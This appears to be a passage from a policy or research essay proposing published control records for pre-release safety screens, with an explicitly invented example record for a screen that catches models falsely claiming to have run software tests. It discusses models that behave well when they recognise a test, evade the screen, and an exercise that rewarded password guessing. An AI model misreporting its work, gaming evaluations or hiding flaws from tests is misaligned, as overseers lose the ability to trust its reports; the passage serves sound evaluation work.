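A developer could publish each clean result with a short record of how the screen performed on controls. The invented entries below describe a version of the example screen that uses 200 rollouts per model to look for models that claim to have run software tests when they have not.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model rarely claims to have run tests that it did not run, in English-language coding tasks |
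| Screen | 200 rollouts, flag at 17 failures; versions of the scenarios, simulated user and judge fixed before testing |
| Candidate's result | 5 failures in 200 |
| Run control | Organism failed in 118 rollouts (accepted range 100 to 140); Z' = 0.74 for this organism and one benign model |
| Rejected runs | 1, because of a fault in the judge; the candidate had 4 failures in it |
| Graded controls | Flagged 8 of 8 models with a 20% failure rate, 6 of 8 at 10% and 0 of 8 at 5% |
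| Kinds of flaw unknown to the screen's designers | Flagged 4 of 6 |
| Models trained to behave well when they recognise a test | Flagged 1 of 4 |
| Benign fine-tuned models | Flagged 1 of 20 |
| Source of controls | A separate team built 38 unsafe models and discarded 3 that did not show their flaw |
| Not covered | Other languages, very long tasks, several models working together |
| Valid until | Any change to the screen, or a candidate clearly more capable than the controls |

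The Z' of 0.74 shows that the run worked, but it is the least informative number in the record for a release decision. The graded controls show that the screen is not sensitive to a failure rate of 5%. The screen caught four of six unfamiliar kinds of failing model, which suggests a sensitivity of about 67%. At that sensitivity, a pass would lower a 2% risk to 0.7%. If the developer is more worried about models that recognise tests, the best estimate of sensitivity is 25%, and a pass would lower the risk only to 1.6%. Both estimates are very uncertain. With two misses in six, the true miss rate could be as high as 73%.

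The record is deliberately limited to supporting one claim about one behaviour, so a developer would need separate records for sabotage and for help with weapons. The developer would also have to report poor results. A company that published "1 of 4" while its competitors published nothing might look less careful than they did, which is a good argument for requiring the record from every company.

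Full details of the controls should stay private, since future models could learn to recognise published scenarios. The developer could publish the counts and let an outside assessor inspect the models and transcripts. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* must already keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years and give them to the AI Office on request. Adding the control results to those records would take little extra work.

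The expiry entry matters because a check that worked on one generation of models can fail on the next. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic discovered that some of its computer-use exercises rewarded the model for guessing passwords. Its staff had tested the exercises beforehand, but with older models that were not capable enough to find certain tricks, and they had not rechecked the older exercises after improving the testing procedure. A full audit then found that about half of the computer-use exercises encouraged cheating or made it possible.
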